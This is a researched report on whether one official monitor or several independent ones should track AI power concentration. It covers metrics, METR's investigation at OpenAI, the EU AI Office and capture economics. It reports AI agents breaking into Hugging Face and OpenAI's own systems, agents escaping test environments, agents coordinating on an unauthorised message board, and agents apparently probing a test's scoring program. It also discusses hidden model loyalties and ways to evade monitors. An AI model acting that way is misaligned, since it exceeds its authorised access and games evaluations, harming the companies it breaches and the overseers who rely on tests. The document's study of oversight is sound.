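# One official monitor or many independent ones for tracking AI power

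## What would a monitor of AI power watch, and what are the two designs?

AI power concentration happens when a small group gains unchecked power over other people by controlling AI systems or what those systems need, such as chips and data centres. The group could be company executives, officials or a whole government. Several researchers fear that advances in AI will make such concentration far easier than it has ever been, and they want somebody to measure it. A monitor would regularly collect evidence on who holds AI power and publish its findings, but would not regulate anyone. There could be one official monitor, or several independent ones that watch the same things. No known study directly compares these two designs for AI. Most of the evidence comes from theory and from monitors in other fields, and some of it may not apply to AI.

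In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme when AI has enabled an actor to acquire power, the actor has used that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result has become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A monitor is most useful while an actor is still acquiring power, because once that power is entrenched, people can no longer act on the monitor's reports. However, the evidence is most ambiguous at this early stage.

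### Three routes to concentrated power

*Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes to such concentration. The first is power grabs, in which people use AI to seize existing institutions. A head of state might command military systems trained to obey him ahead of the law, or the leaders of an AI company might build hidden loyalties into models that governments later install. The second route, economic forces, works more slowly. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, the government would lose its self-interested reason to look after its voters. A sufficiently rich actor could also bypass the institutions meant to restrain it. The third route, epistemic interference, erodes people's ability to understand what is going on and to coordinate against it.

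The routes reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, seizing institutions makes it easier to amass wealth and control information, and a confused public does not resist either of the other two routes. Experts disagree about which route matters most. Epistemic interference is the least studied of the three, according to the profile.

It is also the route that makes monitoring itself a target, because a monitor lets outsiders see who holds power, and anyone trying to amass power has a reason to prevent that. The 80,000 Hours profile lists four ways monitoring could fail. Companies and governments may conceal what they are doing. Events may move so fast that only those with the best AI can follow them, which would leave an annual report out of date. People may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the firms that built them, and a monitor that uses a commercial model to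 read its documents would face the same problem. Powerful groups may also aim persuasion campaigns at the legislators and officials who would otherwise act on a monitor's findings. The profile supports these arguments with an invented scenario in which a company supplies data analytics and AI advisers to the council that oversees it, but nobody has yet shown this happening to a monitor of AI.

According to the same profile, power may stay spread out because the feedback from automated AI research may be weak, rivals may catch up, or existing regulation may be enough. A monitor must therefore be able to report dispersal as readily as concentration. It must watch both governments and firms, since stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

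### Six things to track

Based on these routes, a monitor could track six things: shares of computing power, the gap between a developer's internal and released models, the leader's margin over its followers, exclusive government contracts, ownership ties, and who can give orders to military or administrative AI. None of these directly tracks epistemic interference, and the nearest sign of it would be a growing amount of missing information about the six.

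Computing power is the easiest to measure, though the result depends on which part of the supply chain one counts. Stead and Hobbs cite figures from other sources that give the chip designer Nvidia 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Economists usually summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. Four equal firms score 2,500, a single firm scores 10,000, and Nvidia's 83% alone would give the chip market a score of 6,889 or more. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because it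 matters why concentration rose. The conduct that should alarm a monitor is foreclosure, where a firm uses its control of a bottleneck to deny rivals an input they need.

The gap between internal and released models is much harder to see. According to 80,000 Hours, companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies advanced AI, treats exclusive access as one of three main risk factors for a coup, because executives or officials could cite security or productivity to reserve the newest capabilities for themselves, then use them for planning, persuasion or hacking. A monitor would want to know how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it, and how many people have access during that time. Outsiders are also learning less about released models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index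 Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. A monitor can learn a lot about chips from open access, meaning data that anyone can gather, but very little about internal models. To track internal models, it needs either voluntary access, which the developer can withdraw, or compelled access, which requires a law.

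Public evidence suggests that the leading AI developer is not far ahead. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects economic statistics, finds that AI models stay on the frontier of quality and price for only a few months, and interprets this as a sign of competition. It also notes that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China, so the frontier appears concentrated in two countries even though firms compete closely. But because this frontier is defined partly by price, it covers only models that are on sale. A developer could trade places with its rivals in public every few months while holding a much longer lead with models it hasn't released. This is a reason to track a developer's lead together with the gap between its internal and public models.

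A monitor would watch for exclusive government contracts. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, so the monitor would count the suppliers behind each critical system and flag any system with only one. It would also track ownership ties, partly because they can make several firms behave as one. Ties can also be circular, with company A investing in B, B in C, and C in A, which inflates the apparent value of all three.

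Command over military and administrative AI bears most directly on power grabs, and it is the hardest item to measure by counting. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. To check this, a monitor would need to know whose instructions each system follows and what the system does when an order from the head of state conflicts with the law. Much of that information will be secret. A hidden loyalty would be even harder to monitor, since careful testing might not reveal it. A monitor could do little more than record whether independent auditors had examined the model and its training data.

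### The AI Power Disparity Index and its neighbours

The nearest published design for such a monitor is the index proposed in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025). The paper states that no aggregate measure existed for tracking shifts in AI power over time and between actors, and sets out a framework for one. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's view that power is always power over somebody, and breaks actor A's power over actor B into parts. A's bases are the resources it can draw on, and its means are the ways it uses them. The scope is the range of B's behaviour that A can affect, and the degree is how far A can change the probability that B acts in a certain way. The paper adds what A gives up to exert the influence and what B gives up by complying.

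In a technology company's power over a university, the bases are money and computing power, and the means are research grants and jobs. The scope might be the university's choice of research topics, and the degree would be how much more likely a given topic becomes once the company wants it studied. Together these form a profile, but Kim and colleagues warn that its entries may not be comparable enough to add up. They begin with four groups of actors (academia, civil society, the technology sector and government), which makes twelve relations to assess, since A's power over B differs from B's over A. Splitting the technology sector into ten companies, as they suggest one might, would raise the number of relations to 156.

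Experts would choose the indicators by the Delphi method, which polls specialists in rounds. Participants answer anonymously, facilitators send back a summary of the answers, and participants revise them until they stabilise. Anonymity would help participants speak freely, because they hold power over one another, and a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a company that funds the field. The finished index would include a profile of each actor, a set of scores for each pair of actors and a written report.

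As published, it contains no measurements. Kim and colleagues also choose a design without arguing for it. They want a single mixed group of experts to update the figures, preferably within an established project such as Stanford's AI Index. That would be one monitor, though an unofficial one, and people from the companies it measures would help choose the metrics.

No monitor built on those dimensions appears to have started work since. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing in operation, a public map of business ties. Its software searches the web month by month for news of 36 large model developers, and a language model from OpenAI, one of the companies mapped, extracts from each page who supplies, owns, funds, regulates or buys from whom. By the end of October 2026 the software had gathered over 13,000 documents, and after filtering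 the map showed 4,520 organisations with some 37,000 ties. A manual check of 50 entries confirmed 45 in full; four had sources that the checkers could no longer verify, and one gave the wrong status for a deal. The map covers ownership and government purchases, two of the six items above, and partly covers a third, computing power. It cannot cover private deals or internal models, and it relies heavily on English-language sources.

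Whether the map shows rising concentration depends on the measure. Cen and colleagues find that the strongest tenth of companies hold 80% of all ties. That share has tended upwards since the end of 2023, and so has the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when every company has equally many ties to 1 when one company has them all. They conclude that concentration is growing. But the reciprocal of the HHI, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI, rose too, and taken alone that suggests ties are becoming more dispersed. The measures can be reconciled because the number of companies on the map also grew, but a monitor that published only one of them could in good faith have reported either rising or falling concentration. All three measures count reported ties, not revenue, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

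Other attempts measure related things. In *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, Snell, Mohamed and colleagues score 27 countries on how vulnerable their politics are to damage from AI, from 86.2 for Denmark down to 28.6 for China. The scores don't show who holds power, and the team calls the index an early pilot. New Zealand drops from tenth place to nineteenth when they average the components geometrically instead of arithmetically. Asymmetric Intelligence's *Concentration Index* is an automated web page that rates computing power, models, data, talent, capital and regulatory access. Its makers label the data "AI-Unverified", so the page is evidence of little beyond demand for a monitor.

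### One official monitor, several independent ones, and the range between

A single official monitor is one body, created by law or treaty, whose findings count as the authoritative ones. A polycentric network is several monitors covering the same ground, with no common superior able to direct or close them all. These are the ends of a range. An official body with two or three university trackers working alongside it falls somewhere in the middle. Five agencies that answer to one minister are much closer to the official end than five independent ones would be, because the minister could close them all.

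People most easily overlook the words "the same ground" in the definition. If two bodies both estimate how much of the world's computing power each large company controls, and one loses its funding, the other still publishes an estimate. If instead one body tracks computing power and the other tracks government contracts, nobody is watching computing power once the first closes. The first arrangement is redundancy and the second is division of labour. Both are useful, but only redundancy keeps the task going when one monitor fails.

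Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, sort military examples of redundancy by whether the units are alike and whether the commander needs only the best result or uses them all. Parallel communication lines are alike, and one message getting through is enough. The American nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles has different units that can each carry out the same mission alone. Blanken and Lepore call this mission overlap, and its advantage is that whatever disables one kind of unit may spare the others. When identical units add to total output, as when the United States went from five armoured divisions to sixteen in the Second World War, losing a unit means losing its work.

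For monitors, mission overlap would mean that one body estimates computing power from chip sales and another from the electricity that data centres draw. Two bodies that both rely on company announcements are closer to parallel lines, and both could fail if companies stopped publishing them. That would be a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes several monitors fail together. The analogy with missiles is weak in one respect, because a commander can usually tell which missile hit, while a reader with two estimates of who holds AI power often cannot tell which is better.

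By this standard, the present trackers are not yet a polycentric network. They have no common superior, but they mostly do different jobs. Cen and colleagues map ties, Stanford HAI surveys the field as a whole, and Snell and colleagues score countries.

### The earlier debate over centralising AI governance

The most direct comparison of one AI body with many is *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which covers governance as a whole, not only monitoring. It followed a 2018 proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI, which the G7 rejected the next year, after which talks moved to the OECD. Cihon, Maas and Kemp use the history of treaties and international organisations to assess whether AI governance should be centralised. They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution houses the coordination,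 oversight or regulation of AI issues. They also treat it as a spectrum, with trade near the centralised end, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the environment near the other. They weigh six considerations.

| Consideration | Bearing on centralisation | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For | Fear of clashing with WTO rules led drafters of environmental treaties to avoid trade measures |
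| Efficiency and participation | For | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements multiply meetings, reports and secretariats |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Breadth against depth | Against | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved intellectual property from forum to forum until they got their way; campaigners against landmines also switched forums, and won a ban |
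| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Scattered trade treaties did merge into the WTO, after decades |

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Since they expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, they advised monitoring whether the various bodies contradict one another, whether they take steps to cooperate, and whether anyone fills the gaps. Their historical cases illustrate the considerations well but do not test them, because they did not count how often central bodies outperformed scattered ones.

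The problem of slowness applies fully to any monitor that needs a treaty before it can start, because a place on the AI frontier lasts a few months. The dilemma of breadth and depth applies less, because a state that joins a monitor gives up information but accepts no limits on what it builds. A monitor with compelled access would bring back much of that difficulty. A monitor also lacks the binding rules that gave the WTO its power. Something similar to forum shopping can happen with monitors, when a company or government invites or cites whichever one is likely to be lenient.

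Cihon and colleagues observe that a decentralised system fails only if all its institutions fail at once. This is true if the institutions are redundant, but if each has its own task, the failure of any one leaves that task undone. The strongest argument for a network of monitors therefore depends on redundancy, which existing trackers mostly lack.

### Criteria for comparing the designs

Seven criteria bear on the choice between one official monitor and a network.

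1. Access to data, whether open, voluntary or compelled.
2. Clout, the ability to make governments, companies and courts act on a finding.
3. Resistance to capture, which occurs when a monitor comes to serve those it watches, or the government of the day, instead of the public.
4. Reliability, which has two sides: a miss is a failure to report a real concentration of power, and a false alarm is a report of one that is not there.
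5. The handling of conflicting findings, including what readers do when monitors disagree and whether the watched parties can exploit it.
6. Survivability, the chance that credible findings keep appearing after someone powerful tries to stop them.
7. Cost, in money and scarce expertise, and in the time that companies and officials spend answering the same question twice.

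## What can an official body find out and do that independent monitors cannot?

A government can give an official monitor the legal right to demand documents, while a university or a charity can only ask for them. Governments and courts are also more likely to act on official findings. These are the usual arguments for a single official body. The right to demand documents is more useful for some questions than others. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but they would need an AI company's internal records to find out who used its unreleased models last month.

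The table shows, for each of the six items a monitor could track, which information is public and which a company or government would have to hand over, voluntarily or because a law requires it.

| Item | What open access supplies | What takes voluntary or compelled access |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of computing power | Size, location and growth of large data centres | Who uses each site, and how much of it: voluntary, or compelled where the parties keep it secret |
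| Gap between internal and released models | Release dates, and whatever the developer announces | When internal use began and who had access: voluntary or compelled |
| The leader's margin over its followers | Test scores of released models | Test scores of unreleased models: compelled, since every leading developer has to answer |
| Exclusive government contracts | Published tenders, budgets and awards | Secret contracts: compelled, with security clearance |
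| Ownership ties | Company filings and announced deals | Private deals and their terms: compelled |
| Command over military or administrative AI | Laws and published rules | Whose orders each system follows: compelled, with security clearance |

Secret contracts and military command are harder to monitor than the rest, even for an official body, because the government itself keeps the information secret. The monitor would need staff with security clearances and a government willing to give them access.

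### Estimating computing power from outside

Independent monitors have made the most progress in tracking computing power. The most fully documented method is in *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI's guide to its public database of large AI data centres. Epoch's researchers find sites through news stories, company announcements, other databases and social media. They then check satellite images for cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Because diesel generators pollute the air, American operators normally need a permit to run them, and these permits often state the number and capacity of the generators.

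Cooling equipment gives away a site's power because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch's researchers worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can carry away. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity available to computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. To estimate computing capacity, they work out which chips the owner was probably buying at the time and divide the site's power by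 the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and other equipment.

Epoch AI's researchers compare several kinds of evidence where they can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. They once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's public log, lists later changes, such as the reduction of the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from 184 to 170 MW in November 2026.

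Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle as the largest site in the database that month, at about 1,037 MW, followed by the AI company xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW. Epoch AI reports that its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that is a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW. The two estimates differ by only about 90 MW, so the ranking could easily be wrong.

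Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for anyone trying to work out shares of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch's researchers estimate that their database covered 46% of that capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Even a monitor that measured a building perfectly would not always know whose power it adds to, because AI developers rent capacity from cloud companies and often keep the arrangement for a particular site secret.

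There is some redundancy here, but less than there might seem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a second model based on satellite images, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. But SemiAnalysis sells its results to companies instead of publishing them, and both organisations would struggle if their image suppliers stopped selling.

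Open evidence reveals much less about what happens inside a company. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about whether outsiders could detect AI systems that had slipped out of human control. It concludes that open sources can complement closed ones but cannot replace them, because many of the most telling traces are proprietary, such as internal logs of requests to a model. It rates a system copying itself across infrastructure as hard to detect from outside and much easier to detect with a regulator's access. The paper is about loss of control rather than concentrated power, but a monitor of power would want many of the same logs. If executives used an unreleased model on their own servers to plan a takeover, the evidence would be in those logs and probably nowhere else.

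Bollinger and colleagues were more hopeful about procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which they considered easy to collect but only moderately informative. An independent monitor could use these records to count the suppliers behind a government's published AI contracts.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

A company can choose to let outsiders see much more. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face could reconstruct around 17,600 actions from its side, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, but only OpenAI held the records of the agents' written reasoning.

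OpenAI opened some of those records to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an unauthorised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers. That aim is hard to see without the transcripts, and Hardwareluxx still gave the search for answers as the motive.

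OpenAI, however, limited the investigation. It chose the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training, where agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. METR did not assess the company's safeguards or its plans for fixing them. Its staff could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they received only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI's staff had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a second, much fuller set.

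METR could publish the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI let METR publish thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred. METR states at the start of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This gives readers some protection, since METR could have used that statement to warn them if OpenAI had removed something important.

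The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, about 5% of which were running on that same model. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

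METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage other AI developers from inviting investigators. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls during editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An official investigator with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about future invitations, although a government could put pressure on it in other ways.

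A reader who commented on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms. The reader wanted the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested a law to compel this after serious incidents if companies refused. METR itself has called for a deeper investigation than the one it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such an inquiry would trace the behaviour to specific training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address the causes, which could take weeks or months.

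In September 2026 two companies promised more lasting access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company would embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem as it develops, whereas METR reached its agreement with OpenAI sixteen days after the period under investigation had ended. But either company could take back its promise, and what evaluators learn would depend heavily on the terms of their access. If they may look only at safety tests, they would learn little about who is using an unreleased model, or for what.

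Voluntary access also makes concentration hard to measure, because a monitor needs the industry total to calculate one company's share. Suppose that three of five developers disclose their computing power, as 30, 20 and 10 units. The largest of the three appears to have half. If the two that refused have 40 units each, its real share is about 21%, and the monitor has missed the two largest companies, which it most needed to watch. Companies also have less reason to volunteer information when they have more to hide. Open estimates such as Epoch AI's can fill part of the gap for computing power, but satellite images can't show the models a company keeps internal.

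### Compelled access under the EU's AI Act

An official body can put the same question to every company and penalise those that mislead it. The nearest example for AI is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act. It is a regulator, so it does more than a monitor would, but its powers show what a law can make possible. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and documents from the providers of general-purpose AI models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, and order corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which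 ranks these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

The European Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so some of the information should arrive before a model is on sale. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to risks. An independent monitor can receive leaks too, but it cannot order the company to produce the documents that would confirm them.

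Drawing on his work representing providers, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and might lead to formal investigations. METR, by comparison, had inside access to one company.

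It is unclear how binding these letters were. They were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision. Under EU competition law, which makes the same distinction, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a false answer, while a formal decision obliges it to answer. If the AI Office works the same way, it has so far used only the weaker kind of request. The companies did reply, and the office was still analysing their answers in November.

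On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further, specific questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the reasons that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave journalists in Lisbon. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

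A company cannot report information it does not have, even when the law requires it to report. The official body had also learned things from the press that it had not learned through its own channels. METR published its findings on 26 August, more than two months before the Commission sent its questions about the incidents.

The Act's reach is also disputed. It largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether it applies to the agents' attacks. Hardwareluxx reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Nobody had established a breach of the Act by mid-October. The outcome matters for monitoring AI power because the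 same exemption might cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. If so, the Commission's power to compel access would be weakest for the models that outsiders know least about.

Even a generous reading of the Act would leave most of the six items uncovered. Its purpose is to make models safe and transparent, so the AI Office can ask about a model's training, tests and risks, but it has no general mandate to study ownership ties or exclusive government contracts. Military uses fall outside the Act, as the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, acknowledged in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The Act also obliges officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. An official monitor would therefore need its own law, with a list of what it may demand and a rule on what it may publish. Otherwise it could be unable to publish much of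 what it learns.

It would also need people. Before its new powers took effect, the office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. METR used three people and a lot of computing for six days to examine part of one incident at one company. Forty people could not often examine 30 companies that closely.

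### Official bodies with too little data

Financial supervisors have long had legal powers over banks, but many still know little about the AI suppliers that banks depend on. The evidence comes from *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In early 2025 the Board asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

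Many of these authorities ask financial firms whether they use AI from outside suppliers. Only a few ask how critical that AI is to the business or study public data on concentration among the suppliers. They define AI differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Most of their surveys and reporting exercises are voluntary, and most are irregular. Just over half of the supervisors that collect such data publish any combined results. The Financial Stability Board counts dependence on outside suppliers among the risks particularly difficult to monitor, because data are scarce and the suppliers are not very open.

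A supervisor's powers usually cover the bank but not the AI supplier, which holds the information. A bank can name its supplier, but it may not know whose chips or models that supplier relies on. Authorities also mostly choose not to use the powers they do have to require answers. The Financial Stability Board can encourage them to share data and agree on indicators, but its decisions are not binding. A single international monitor of AI power could easily end up in the same position, with one recognised name but a set of incompatible national surveys.

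The survey is from early 2025, and many of the authorities were planning to collect more information. Their concern is also financial stability rather than who holds power. But how far a sector depends on a few AI suppliers is close to what a monitor of power would ask. These official bodies also had experienced staff and established relations with the firms they supervise.

### Clout, and who can take it away

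If a monitor with good data finds that one company is pulling ahead of all the others, someone else has to act on the finding, because the monitor cannot regulate. The argument for a single recognised body is that governments can agree in advance to accept its findings as fact. A legislature could write those findings into law, for instance by requiring an agency to find a second supplier whenever the monitor reports that the agency has only one. Such a rule is much harder to write around university trackers, which may change from year to year. Courts also find it easier to rely on a body that a statute names.

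Independent monitors have some influence, often through official bodies. The Commission asked about attacks it had read about in the newspapers, and unlike the journalists who drew attention to them, it could threaten a fine.

However, governments can withdraw the authority they give an official monitor or the access they grant it. Iran withdrew access even from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under treaty. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attacks. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, the president put the law into force on 2 July, and the agency's inspectors left the country within days.

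That September the agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, but its inspectors could no longer verify where the material was. Iran remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout 2025, so the agency still had the legal right to inspect but could not use it.

This is an extreme case, since few monitors will have to work in a country under bombardment. But it shows that the more serious the consequences of a monitor's findings, the more reason the watched party has to shut the monitor out. By contrast, a think tank can keep publishing for years if its reports change nothing.

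In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful AI models to comply with an American national security order, and Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, protested that Europe was not a security risk (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). The order did not concern monitoring, but a government that can restrict access to a model might also try to keep foreign evaluators away from it, and the company would then have to choose which government to disobey. Since most leading models are American or Chinese, an international monitor would depend heavily on the goodwill of Washington and Beijing.

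Defenders of official bodies can reply that the public at least notices when one is expelled. Iran needed a vote in parliament, and the world knew about it at once. An AI company could stop inviting METR without announcing it, and outsiders might not notice for months. An official monitor could discourage refusals by publishing each one, along with the question the company or government declined to answer. That would warn the public, but it would not recover the lost data. After the inspectors left Iran, private analysts kept studying satellite images of the damaged sites, which showed the buildings and tunnel entrances but not the uranium.

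## Is one monitor easier to capture than several?

If any monitor can publish its findings, adding monitors makes it harder for a company to hide a concentration of power, because the company has to silence all of them. But it can also make it easier to cast doubt on the evidence, because influencing one monitor may be enough to make the public doubt what the others found.

Suppose three monitors have evidence that a developer controls far more computing power than it admits. The developer could win over the first for $2 million, the second for $3 million and the third for $5 million. To hide the evidence, it would have to win over all three, for $10 million. To cast doubt on the evidence, it would only need the first monitor to report finding nothing unusual, for $2 million. If the only monitor were an official one with a price of $5 million, the developer could hide the evidence for half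 as much and also get an official all-clear.

The developer need not pay these prices in bribes. It might instead offer research grants, access to its models or the prospect of a job. Once the first two monitors have agreed to stay silent, the third can ask for a lot more, because it knows the developer will have wasted $5 million if it refuses. On the other hand, three monitors that share one budget may each be poorer than a single well-funded body, and cheaper to win over. If the same foundation pays for all three, the developer may only need to influence the foundation.

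Where anyone can publish, the developer can also set up a fourth monitor of its own instead of corrupting an existing one. How much it gains depends on what readers do with contradictory reports. A government can also replace the staff of its official monitor, as Argentina's did at the national statistics office in 2007, but it usually can't do that to a university tracker.

### Splitting what the regulators know

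The economists Laffont and Martimort (1999) show in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that dividing a regulator's work among several regulators can make corruption harder, even if all of them are self-interested.

In models of this kind, a firm knows more about its own costs than the government does. The government pays the firm to provide a service and has to pay enough to cover high costs, so a firm with low costs can claim that they are high and keep the difference. Sometimes a regulator finds proof of the true costs. The firm will then offer the regulator a bribe to hide it, up to the profit it would otherwise lose. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to offer at least as much for the proof. The threat of capture therefore costs the government money even if nobody ever takes a bribe.

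Laffont and Martimort then split the work between two regulators. Each can discover a different fact about the firm, and neither knows what the other has found.

An example with invented numbers shows why this weakens the secret bargain. The firm makes an extra profit of 10 if two facts both stay hidden, 4 if one comes out and nothing if both do. A single regulator with proof of both can demand 10 for hiding them. With proof of only one, it can demand 6, because the firm's profit would drop from 10 to 4 if that fact came out.

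Now suppose a different regulator looks for proof of each fact. Hiding either fact is worth 6 to the firm if the other stays hidden, but only 4 if the other comes out. Neither regulator knows whether the other fact will come out, so the most either can demand and be certain the firm will accept is 4. The government can therefore keep each regulator honest with a reward of 4. It pays 8 instead of 10 when both find proof, and 4 instead of 6 when only one does.

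The result depends on regulators making only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. Laffont and Martimort find that, under this condition, the result also holds for different firm preferences and a different order of events. But the condition is hard to meet. In the example, a bolder regulator could ask for 6. If the firm refused, the regulator could still hand over the proof and collect the reward of 4, so it would lose nothing by asking for more unless the firm might report the attempted bribe.

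The regulators must also keep their findings from each other, because two regulators who share what they know can bargain as one. An honest authority above them must also set and pay their rewards. A polycentric network has no such authority, so the model fits several agencies under one honest government better than it fits a group of independent monitors.

It also applies better to regulators that divide the work than to regulators that duplicate it. If one regulator gives in, whatever it was responsible for finding stays hidden, because nobody else was looking for it. The equivalent for AI would be to give one body the records of who uses a company's internal models, give another the company's government contracts, and forbid them to share information. That might make each body harder to corrupt, but a monitor of AI power often needs to combine such information, for instance to notice that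 the officials who sign a contract also have exclusive access to the model.

### A second monitor after an accident

Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, study something closer to redundancy. In their model two monitors look for the same fact, but at different times. A firm runs a dangerous activity and decides whether to take precautions. Society wants it to take them when

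damage from an accident × reduction in the probability of an accident ≥ cost of the precautions.

Precautions that cut the probability of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2% are worth up to $3 million. The firm may still prefer to save the money, because it could not pay for all the damage.

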